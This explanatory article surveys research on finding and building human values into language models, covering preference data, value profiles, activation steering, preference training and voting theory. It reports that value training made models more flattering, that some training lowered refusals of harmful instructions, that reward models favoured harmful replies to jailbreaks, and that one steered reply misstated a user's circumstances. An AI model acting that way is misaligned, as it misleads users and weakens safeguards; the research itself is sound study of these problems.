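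The principles that emerge from ordinary data are often unflattering. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and 58% in PRISM. Guessing would match 50%. In another dataset, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs, but it matched people's choices in 73% of those.

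In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify how replies differ before looking at which ones people chose. They convert both replies in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the result down into recurring differences. It learns 32 for each dataset, and about four appear in a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each difference, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit new examples. Finally, they calculate how much each difference raises or lowers a reply's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

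They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the larger effects.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
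| PRISM | Neutral tone that avoids partisan language | +9 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |

The datasets also contradict one another. Joking replies did better on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but worse in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Developers often mix such datasets, so the combined data may both reward and punish the same behaviour.

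Developers can act on a pattern once they know about it. When Chatbot Arena users rejected a reply for refusing a request, the request was often harmful and the refusal correct. The method revealed this pattern, but Movva and colleagues themselves judged that the users had chosen wrongly. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere.

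### Do these patterns explain why people chose?

When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that the replies brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. Participants in Community Alignment may therefore have disliked the irrelevance rather than environmentalism itself, especially since 75% of them identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. Someone who asks for a birthday cake recipe may care about the climate and still not want to hear about the carbon footprint of butter. A reward model could miss this distinction and score suggestions about sustainability lower even for a user who asks for them.

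Both methods can show which features go with people's choices and can predict new choices to some extent. Movva and colleagues' features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model, whose scores come without readable reasons. Neither method shows that a feature caused the choice. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, just as honesty, brevity and tone could each explain the planner's choice of the campground.

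The replies people choose between also limit what researchers can learn. If both replies in every pair recommend the cheaper option, the choices reveal nothing about how much people care about cost. Movva and colleagues saw this problem when they compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose participants had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies differed mainly in style and in whether the model would discuss the subject. Community Alignment's differed more in content, because its creators had asked a model for replies with diverse values. Researchers need that kind of difference to learn much about which values people favour.

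Some participants in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a reply. The method never used these explanations, so they offer a partial check on it. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the features found in that pair of replies in 60% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those that were absent. The explanations are an imperfect standard, since people are often poor at describing their own reasoning.

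An experiment could show more. Researchers could change only the length of the campground reply and see whether people still chose it. If people switched, the researchers would know that length had caused it, but not whether the planner values her time, finds long answers condescending or was reading on her phone in a supermarket queue.

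## How can chosen values be built into a model?

Sometimes a developer already knows which values to build in, because a user has filled in the PVQ or a company has chosen them, but the model still has to use them. Recognising a value in text, predicting what someone who holds it would say, and acting on it in a reply are separate abilities, and success at one doesn't prove the others. For example, a model might recognise family loyalty in a message and predict how a loyal daughter would answer a survey about care homes, yet still advise every user to put their career first.

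### Predicting what a person would say

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven language models short descriptions of a person with one dominant value, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". The models then answered the PVQ and five questionnaires about personality and behaviour, including one about which charities they would support. Values that go together in people also went together in the models' answers, roughly forming Schwartz's circle. On average, the links between values and behaviour in the models' answers correlated at .59 with those found in human studies.

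Some of this success is unsurprising because the value descriptions overlap with the PVQ. The description of power, for example, mentions control over people, and the PVQ asks about much the same thing. The behaviour questionnaires are a harder test, but ticking a box about helping neighbours is still very different from advising someone who has to choose between a neighbour and a job. When the researchers replaced the description with a completed PVQ, the average correlation fell to about .42, so models seem to make better use of values described in words than of questionnaire answers.

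Many people have no single dominant value, so a useful description of a person's values has to cover more than one. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such descriptions from people's past ratings, such as which comments they found toxic. A second model read each description and predicted how the same person had rated other items. For example, on whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the second model gave a 94% chance of the answer "immoral" for a profile that put the collective good first, and a 92% chance of "moral" for one that stressed individual liberty.

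A short description inevitably loses some detail. To measure how much, the researchers compared the second model's prediction error when it had no information about the person, when it had the profile, and when it had the original ratings:

share of useful information kept = (error with nothing − error with profile) / (error with nothing − error with ratings)

If the three errors were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would keep (1.00 − 0.85) / (1.00 − 0.80), or 75%, of the useful information. The best profiles kept more than 70% in all four larger datasets.

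Demographic descriptions, such as age and religion, usually helped very little. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong clue and demographics predicted ratings better than the value profiles did. The profiles did better in the other four datasets with demographic data, though two of those were small. Profiles also avoid assuming that people of the same age or religion think alike, and users can read and correct them. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, as with choices between replies. Their system also only predicts ratings, so it doesn't show that a profile would lead to better advice.

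### When advice doesn't match the stated values

A model's actions can contradict its stated values. In an example from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rejected "social power" as a value when asked about health in Nigeria, then selected an action that expressed it.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether a model's written advice matches the values it endorses. They asked GPT-4o which of Schwartz's ten original values it would encourage in each of 4,941 dilemmas, then had it advise the person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored .45, compared with about .30 for random labels. When it reasoned through four steps before answering, it scored slightly lower, .42. Two smaller open models also did worse with reasoning, but Gemini 3 Flash did a little better.

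These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers counted a value missing from the advice as neutral. If GPT-4o endorsed both kindness and tradition but its advice only had room for kindness, tradition would count as a mismatch. Still, the results are a good reason to test a model's replies rather than rely on its account of its values. Rakshit and colleagues also found that rewriting the final reply improved the match more than correcting the reasoning before it.

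### Choosing two values for one question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system that adapts advice to a user's PVQ profile. Few questions involve all 19 values, so a language model first rates each one's relevance on the scale from the WildChat search, with 0 for absent, 0.5 for somewhat relevant and 1 for central. The system then multiplies this rating by the user's centred PVQ score:

target score = user's score for the value × relevance of the value

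The two values with the highest target scores guide the reply. Here is how the calculation might work for the reunion planner's choice between the resort and the campground, with invented figures:

| Value | Her PVQ score | Relevance | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Hedonism | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Universalism–concern | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Self-direction–thought | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
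| Tradition | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Power–resources | −1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The reply should therefore reflect caring and pleasure. Her highest PVQ score, for thinking independently, plays no part because the question doesn't involve it.

The result depends heavily on the relevance ratings. If the model had rated universalism–concern as central, that value's target score would have been 0.8 and fairness would have replaced pleasure. Readers often disagree about such judgements, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same dilemma may raise different values for different people. The formula also gives irrelevant values a score of 0, which is higher than any negative score, so someone who cares little about all the relevant values could get advice based on irrelevant ones.

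### Three ways to steer the reply

The simplest method is targeted prompting. The system adds the two target values and their definitions to the model's instructions, along with up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average. For the planner, the low-ranked values would be tradition and power–resources. The prompt uses the phrase "STRONGLY values" for both target values, even if one of them scored only +0.6. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a study of how well ten models can be steered, instead uses four levels, from strongly valuing something to strongly rejecting it.

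Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the model on about 137 pairs of replies for each value, in which one reply expressed the value and the other didn't. They used the differences in activations to find a direction for that value, then added it during the reply:

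new activations = old activations + strength × direction for the value

If the activations were only three numbers, (0.1, 0.3, 0.7), adding a direction of (0, 0.4, −0.2) at a strength of 1 would give (0.1, 0.7, 0.5). The real lists contain thousands of numbers, and the system added each direction at six layers. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the system stops adding the direction.

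The third method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of extra weights for each value and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, this study's method would need only about 131,000 extra weights. The system can switch on the extra weights for whichever two values it has selected.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained these add-ons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the technique that Jin and colleagues used on WildChat corrections. Here the "preferred" reply was simply the one that expressed the value. In place of a reward model's scores, the Bradley–Terry formula uses the change in how likely the model is to write each reply:

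change for a reply = log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original)

chance that the preferred reply wins = 1 / (1 + e^−β(change for the preferred reply − change for the other reply))

Training adjusts the add-on to push this chance towards 100%. The number β controls how far the model has to move from the original to get there. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other. In natural logarithms, the changes are +0.69 and −0.69, a difference of about 1.39. The formula then gives a 78% chance with β at 0.9, but only 53% with β at 0.1. At the lower β, training therefore keeps pushing the model further.

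### Which method matched the profiles best?

The researchers tested each method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 132 dilemmas and 152 real PVQ profiles. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the values relevant to the dilemma, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile. GPT-4o rated the logic of the replies.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with profile | Logic, from 1 to 5 |
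|---|---|---|
| No personal information | .131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | .292 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering | .336 | 3.46 |
| Targeted prompt | .372 | 3.81 |
| Add-on weights | .377 | 3.70 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | .478 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and add-on weights | .522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference, much as in Sorensen and colleagues' experiments. The targeted prompt did better than the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to selecting the values that matter for the question and contrasting them with lower priorities. The contrast may account for most of the targeted prompt's advantage. When they removed the list of lower priorities in a test on half as many replies, the correlation fell from .363 to .295, almost the same as with the full profile.

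How much the add-ons help also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, the targeted prompt alone scored .541, and including the trained add-ons raised the score only to .593. The researchers suggest that Qwen may follow explicit instructions better, which leaves less for training to improve. They also tried the prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, and the targeted prompt again scored highest, at .354.

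### Would a reader notice the difference?

Language models wrote all 1,501 dilemmas in the dataset, each built around two values in tension. Judging by the WildChat sample, real requests for advice also contain such tensions, but people don't necessarily state both sides as clearly. A language model also scored the replies, and its ratings correlated only .48 with people's.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore asked 51 people to rate how strongly replies expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The targeted prompt raised the average rating for the target values from 4.44 to 4.62 (reported as a rise of 0.19 before rounding). Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt shifted the emphasis as intended. But the shift was small, about a sixth of the gap that people saw between target and irrelevant values in ordinary replies.

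This test covered only prompted replies, and nobody checked by hand whether the best combination (correlation .522) expressed the right values more strongly. Its add-ons were trained on advice written by GPT-4o, and the closely related GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so the scores may reflect familiar wording. People did rate the logic of these replies, and their score of 3.88 was higher than the automatic judge's.

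One published example suggests another problem. A user has been offered a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but she delivers medication to elderly neighbours and helps her sister with newborn twins. She writes that other people could step in, though it would be a scramble and could cause some real harm. Achievement and self-direction rank high in her profile. The ordinary model advises her to stay at home, while every version that used her values recommends the residency.

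The reply from the targeted prompt also claims that there seem to be "arrangements in place" for the people who depend on her, but she didn't write that. A friend who shared her ambition might tell her to go and be honest about the downside, whereas this reply is written as if there were none. One example can't show how often this happens, but a correlation with her profile wouldn't detect it. The researchers wanted to measure consistency with the profile, not whether users liked the replies, so they didn't ask people whether the advice suited them.

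### Why are power and achievement harder to express?

The system worked better for some people than for others. The table gives the rank correlations for users with four different top values.

| User's top value | No personal information | Full profile | Targeted prompt | Prompt and add-on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power–dominance | −.04 | .04 | .23 | .41 |
| Achievement | .11 | .24 | .29 | .43 |
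| Benevolence–caring | .20 | .38 | .44 | .57 |
| Universalism–nature | .24 | .42 | .47 | .61 |

Users who cared most about dominance gained .45 from the best combination, more than those who cared most about nature, but they started so much lower that the replies they received still fit them least well. Putting their full profile in the prompt had almost no effect.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' default training makes them lean towards caring and caution. The GPT-4o experiment by Rakshit and colleagues fits this explanation. When GPT-4o reasoned before giving advice, it often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation but left them out of the reply. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the reply. The residency example may show the same tendency. Even the version with the targeted prompt and add-on weights justifies the user's ambition by saying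 that a better career will let her have a "broader positive impact" later.

There are good reasons to stop an assistant from helping someone dominate other people. But achievement as a value includes the ambitions of a young surgeon or a violinist, and a system that turns every ambition into a way of helping others represents those people badly.

### Does the steering last?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested single replies. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) followed ten-turn conversations between an assistant and another model playing the user. They steered the two models towards the same value or towards opposite ones, such as self-direction and security. They tracked the assistant's values with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate which values are present.

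Without steering, all three assistants tested favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the user and the assistant favoured opposing values, the side that matched this default prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether that side was the user or the assistant.

Instructions given at the start often lost their effect. In one set of conversations, the researchers told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen's score for self-direction relative to security was 2.10 in its first reply but between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply onwards. The score also fell when neither side had instructions, so part of the drop came from the conversation itself. Llama-3.1-8B's score stayed steady in the same test. Reminding the assistant whenever it drifted didn't reliably help.

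The effects of activation steering tended to last longer, but it sometimes made the text incoherent. Steering Qwen towards security made it repeat itself, and its replies scored 25 or less out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 80 normally. Steering it towards self-direction did not cause this problem.

The users were simulated, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check the probe against human judgements, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. A system that gives the reunion planner good advice in its first reply could return to its usual priorities by the time she asks about deposits.

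### Pushing on one value moves others

If Schwartz's circle applies to a model, pushing the model towards caring should also raise neighbouring values such as tolerance, and lower opposing ones such as power. Whether this happens depends partly on how developers find the direction to push. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for finding it. Four calculate a direction from differences in activations, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did. The other three search for the change that best produces the desired answers.

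For Qwen3.5-9B, the directions that came from differences partly matched the layout of Schwartz's circle, with a rank correlation of up to .51. The directions that came from searching for the desired answers did not reliably match it, though they worked about as well on the target value. In multiple-choice tests, methods that matched the circle better were also more likely to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the others had less predictable side effects.

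The match was weaker in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, where the best correlation fell to .33. That version is closer to the models people chat with, so developers can't rely on the circle to predict what else will change.

### Training fifteen values into eight models

Arora and colleagues studied side effects on a larger scale, using values from assistants' replies rather than Schwartz's list. They define a value as a behavioural trait that shows in text. Their 15 values include empathy, honesty, humour and privacy, as well as deception and violence, which they added to test the risks.

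The researchers built the training sets from four existing collections of preference data. They kept the pairs of labelled replies in which only one reply expressed the target value, and marked that reply as preferred even if the original judge had rejected it.

These reversals made up more than half of the empathy set. Of its 66,509 pairs, 35,352 taught the model to prefer an empathetic reply that someone had judged worse, perhaps for reasons unrelated to empathy. This doesn't seem to have made the models less capable, since their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

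The researchers used DPO to train small add-on weights for eight versions of three open models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had also been trained to follow instructions. The researchers then gave the models 6,360 writing tasks on political issues and counted how often the target value appeared in the responses. The table shows the averages across all 15 values for four of the models.

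| Model | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral Nemo, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

For the instruction-trained models, most of the increase came from asking for the value in the prompt. Training alone added less than two percentage points. These results used a β of 0.1. A lower β lets a model move further from the original, which made a big difference for some values. With both training and a prompt, fairness appeared in 47% of replies at a β of 0.1 and 82% at a β of 0.01.

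More training examples didn't always produce a stronger effect. Justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in about half of the replies, while curiosity had 15,758 and appeared in 14%. The test may explain some of this, because an essay about immigration is more likely to bring up justice than curiosity.

### What else changed?

Training a model for one value often brought out related ones. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for deception had the opposite effect in models that had already been through further training. They most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding, which suggests that their earlier training had a stronger effect than the new examples.

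To test safety, Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals, and those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Surprisingly, training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did. Someone who wanted a livelier writing assistant could therefore make it less safe without meaning to. All the instructions were harmful, though, so the test can't show whether the more cautious models also began to refuse reasonable requests.

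Arora and colleagues also tested for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood. Models trained for empathy claimed more often to have emotions and consciousness, and Mistral Nemo, when trained for humour, more often wrote as if it had a body. Whichever value the researchers trained for, the models showed more empathy and affirmed users' opinions and feelings more.

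The researchers describe this as a move towards sycophancy. The evidence is indirect, because telling a grieving user that their feelings make sense isn't flattery, and the test didn't measure whether the models agreed with false claims. All 15 values, including violence, had this effect, which is odd given how different they are. The preference data may contain many warm, affirming replies, in which case training on almost any part of it would make a model more affirming. Training the same models on randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the change comes from the values.

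## Can many people's values be combined into a single set?

A developer could try to build any value from the Claude logs into a model, including "rule-breaking", a label that clustered in chats where Claude strongly resisted the user. If a later count found ten times as much rule-breaking, we would learn that more people were asking for things Claude refuses to provide, but Anthropic would have no new reason to train Claude to break rules. Turning a count of what people say into an alignment target, a description of how a model should behave, requires a judgement about which values deserve weight. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

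A value can be important even if few users express it. For example, few users ask a chatbot to respect the privacy of the relatives they describe, and the relatives aren't in the conversation to ask for it themselves.

Developers who ignore what people value can rely only on their own opinions. They could instead rule out some values, such as cruelty, and let people's priorities decide among the rest. But people disagree about how to prioritize even the values that everyone finds acceptable, so developers would still need a way to combine those priorities.

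### Three majorities that contradict one another

Suppose 100 reunion planners rank three things a venue could offer.

| Planners | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Closeness | Comfort | Low cost |
| 35 | Comfort | Low cost | Closeness |
| 25 | Low cost | Closeness | Comfort |

The planners rank closeness above comfort by 65 to 35, comfort above low cost by 75 to 25, and low cost above closeness by 60 to 40. So whichever priority the assistant follows, a majority would prefer another. Each planner's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described such cycles.

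In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With three or more options, a method can't meet all five of these conditions:

1. It works for any mix of individual rankings.
2. It produces a ranking with no circles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
4. The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever else is on the list.
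5. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition. A reward model always meets it because numerical scores can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. It must therefore fail one of the other conditions.

The first condition is stricter than some questions require. If people disagree only about how long a reply should be, and each prefers lengths nearer their own favourite, majority votes don't form a circle. This doesn't carry over to choices that involve closeness, comfort and cost, because those don't lie along a single line. A company that writes its model's principles without consulting anyone also avoids the circle, but only by violating the fifth condition.

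Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that combine rankings. A method that used how strongly each person felt could avoid its limits, but it would need a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

### A reward model as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward models follow a particular voting rule when people disagree. Known as the Borda count, it ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all of them. For the 100 planners, it works out as follows:

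| Reply that favours | Against closeness | Against comfort | Against low cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 35% | – | 75% | 55.0% |
| Closeness | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Low cost | 60% | 25% | – | 42.5% |

Comfort comes first, although 65 of the 100 planners would rather have closeness.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reply with the higher average share of wins gets the higher score. Training adjusts each reply's score until its predicted share of wins, averaged over all opponents, matches its actual share, and a higher score always raises the predicted share. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores here are about 0.13 for comfort, 0.07 for closeness and −0.20 for low cost. The reward model would then predict that 52% of planners prefer comfort to closeness, when only 35% do.

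The proof assumes unlimited data, a fair spread of comparisons and a model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models only roughly meet these assumptions.

### How the list of replies changes the winner

The Borda count fails Arrow's fourth condition. If developers leave out the low-cost reply, closeness beats comfort by 65 to 35 and takes first place, even though no planner has changed their mind.

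Adding a reply can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant writes a second comfort reply that says much the same as the first, and planners split evenly between the two. Closeness now averages (65 + 65 + 40) / 3, or 56.7%, while each comfort reply averages (35 + 50 + 75) / 3, or 53.3%, so comfort loses first place because it appears twice. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as neighbours.

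Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If ten of the 40 planners who put closeness first pretended to like comfort least, comfort's average would fall to 50%, low cost's would rise to 47.5%, and closeness would win with 52.5%. Paid annotators have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

The Borda count has the advantage of favouring replies that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that such a rule rewards blandness.

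### A small benefit for many, a large one for a few

Comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

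Suppose including a paragraph about grants takes one point of benefit from the 80% of students for whom it is irrelevant, and gives 20 points to the other 20%, who learn how to afford college. Including it raises the average benefit by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but students would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit using only comparisons of which option people prefer, however many it has. They also warn that giving strong feelings more weight could let a few people with extreme views decide what everyone gets. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn more about how strongly people prefer an option, such as asking each person for a second comparison or recording how long they take to choose.

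Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset mixes two standards. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to ordinary requests |
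|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model accepted a quarter of these harmful replies because its training combined two standards with no indication of which one applied, not because anyone had chosen that rate. The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each reply, and judged replies by the low end of the range, which penalises those that people disagree about. One version preferred the harmful reply 13.4% of the time and picked the more helpful reply 66.2% of the time.

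### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

If a reward model could score every reply independently, it would at least respect unanimous preferences. In practice, it calculates scores from features that many replies share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that standard training can then break two basic conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one reply to another, it gets the higher score.
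- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if majority votes on every pair add up to a ranking without circles, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

In a version of their example with invented labels, the reward model scores replies by weighting two features, detail and warmth.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of users like detail and warmth equally, so they rank the replies A, B, C. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so their ranking is C, B, A. Users split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which requires the model to give detail a positive weight and warmth a weight of zero.

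Now add a near-copy of each reply. The copy of C has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more warmth. Both groups prefer it to C, the first because the gain in warmth is larger than the loss in detail, and the second because it has less detail. But the new replies barely change the weights, so the score still depends almost entirely on detail, and the copy scores lower than C. The example also breaks the second condition, since two-thirds of users share a ranking that the model could have produced.

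A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimous preferences can still lose with more complicated formulas and with simple neural networks. Changing the data may help more. They recovered Pareto optimality for models that weight features as in the example, in an idealised case where the comparisons evenly cover all kinds of difference between replies and the differences are equally large. Majority preferences could still lose in that case.

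Other methods meet both conditions. Ge and colleagues' own method favours replies that beat the most other replies in majority votes, and never ranks a reply above one that everyone prefers to it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves that another method meets both conditions and also ranks first any reply that beats each of the others in a majority vote.

These proofs show only that failures are possible, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Thousands of people will rarely all agree anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A reply could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

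### How much do people disagree?

Before building the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) measured disagreement by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers had chosen three of the replies by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

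The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. For example, someone who says they are struggling with a loss might want comfort from their faith, or might prefer to hear that healing takes time. The second runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

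In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced replies, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell on the secular and self-expression side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

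The other 59% of people didn't necessarily dislike the models' replies. They chose from replies the researchers had selected to contrast with one another, and the main analysis excluded every case where someone preferred the ordinary Llama reply. The comparison is better evidence that models' defaults are narrow than that most users want something else.

The models could write more varied replies when asked. With ordinary sampling, a set of four replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four replies that "represent diverse values", this generally rose to about 60%. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the narrow defaults. It reports that explicit signs of culture decline sharply in the data developers use for the later stages of training.

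Narrow defaults also affect what a model can learn from users. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions. Models fine-tuned on data with ordinary replies beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on data with deliberately varied replies beat them about 70–90% of the time.

### Claude and the World Values Survey

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 55 questions from the same survey, favouring those on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the US ranked 14th. Of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, there were 31 on which Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. The table shows four of these 31.

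| Statement | Scale | Claude | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| It is justifiable for parents to beat children | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |
| Men make better political leaders | 1 (agree) to 4 (disagree) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |

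Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions no human population holds, but this result comes partly from comparing one respondent with national averages. Claude's answers are extreme compared with those averages but ordinary for an individual. For example, if 90% of a country's people answered 10 and the rest answered 1, the average would be 9.1. Claude's answer of 10 would be above the average, yet the same as most people's.

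The advice test is closer to how people use an assistant. Pourdavood rewrote each survey question as a personal dilemma. In one, a father from a traditional family writes that his son has just come out as gay. Pourdavood then added "I'm writing to you from" followed by the name of one of 12 countries. Another copy of Claude judged which survey answer each piece of advice implied, and it largely agreed with a human coder on a sample of 40.

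Naming the user's country had little effect on Claude's replies. In the 545 cases with survey data for comparison, the implied answer changed in 138, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's average. Claude left the decision to the user's own values or culture in only 3.5% of replies. On gender and family, 80% of its replies gave clear advice in one direction. However, a single sentence about location is a weak hint, and Claude might respond differently to a user who described her family's customs.

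The study can't show that Claude's written principles caused this pattern, because it didn't include a similar model trained without them. It also can't show which answers Claude ought to give. Moving Claude towards the average on beating children would mean telling some parents that hitting a child can be acceptable. Local custom should count for much more on a question such as whether grown children should live with their parents. Pourdavood wants people from more parts of the world to help write Claude's principles, but says he isn't arguing that Claude should endorse harmful practices.

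### Fair principles without moral agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection, and that they don't have to discover the true morality. He discusses three ways to find such principles. Developers could look for ideas that many traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views by a fair procedure, such as voting.

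A fair procedure gives people who lose a reason to accept the result, as an honest election does. Public principles also let everyone see what they are being asked to accept. But the third route is again subject to Arrow's theorem, and the first two tend to produce principles so general that people can agree on the wording while disagreeing about what it requires.

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, give fairness as an example. Fairness might mean doing the best for whoever is worst off, treating like cases alike, or using different rules for different goods, such as jobs and health care. Even people who agree on one of these meanings need different policies in different settings. A lender that wants to protect the worst off should avoid loans that people can't repay, while a hospital with the same aim should worry more about missing an illness. The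 paper also cites critics who consider human rights a Western idea that other cultures may find hard to adopt.

Gabriel could reply that general principles are only a starting point, and that courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. But courts have judges, appeals and published decisions, which a chatbot user lacks.

### Standards for an assistant's job

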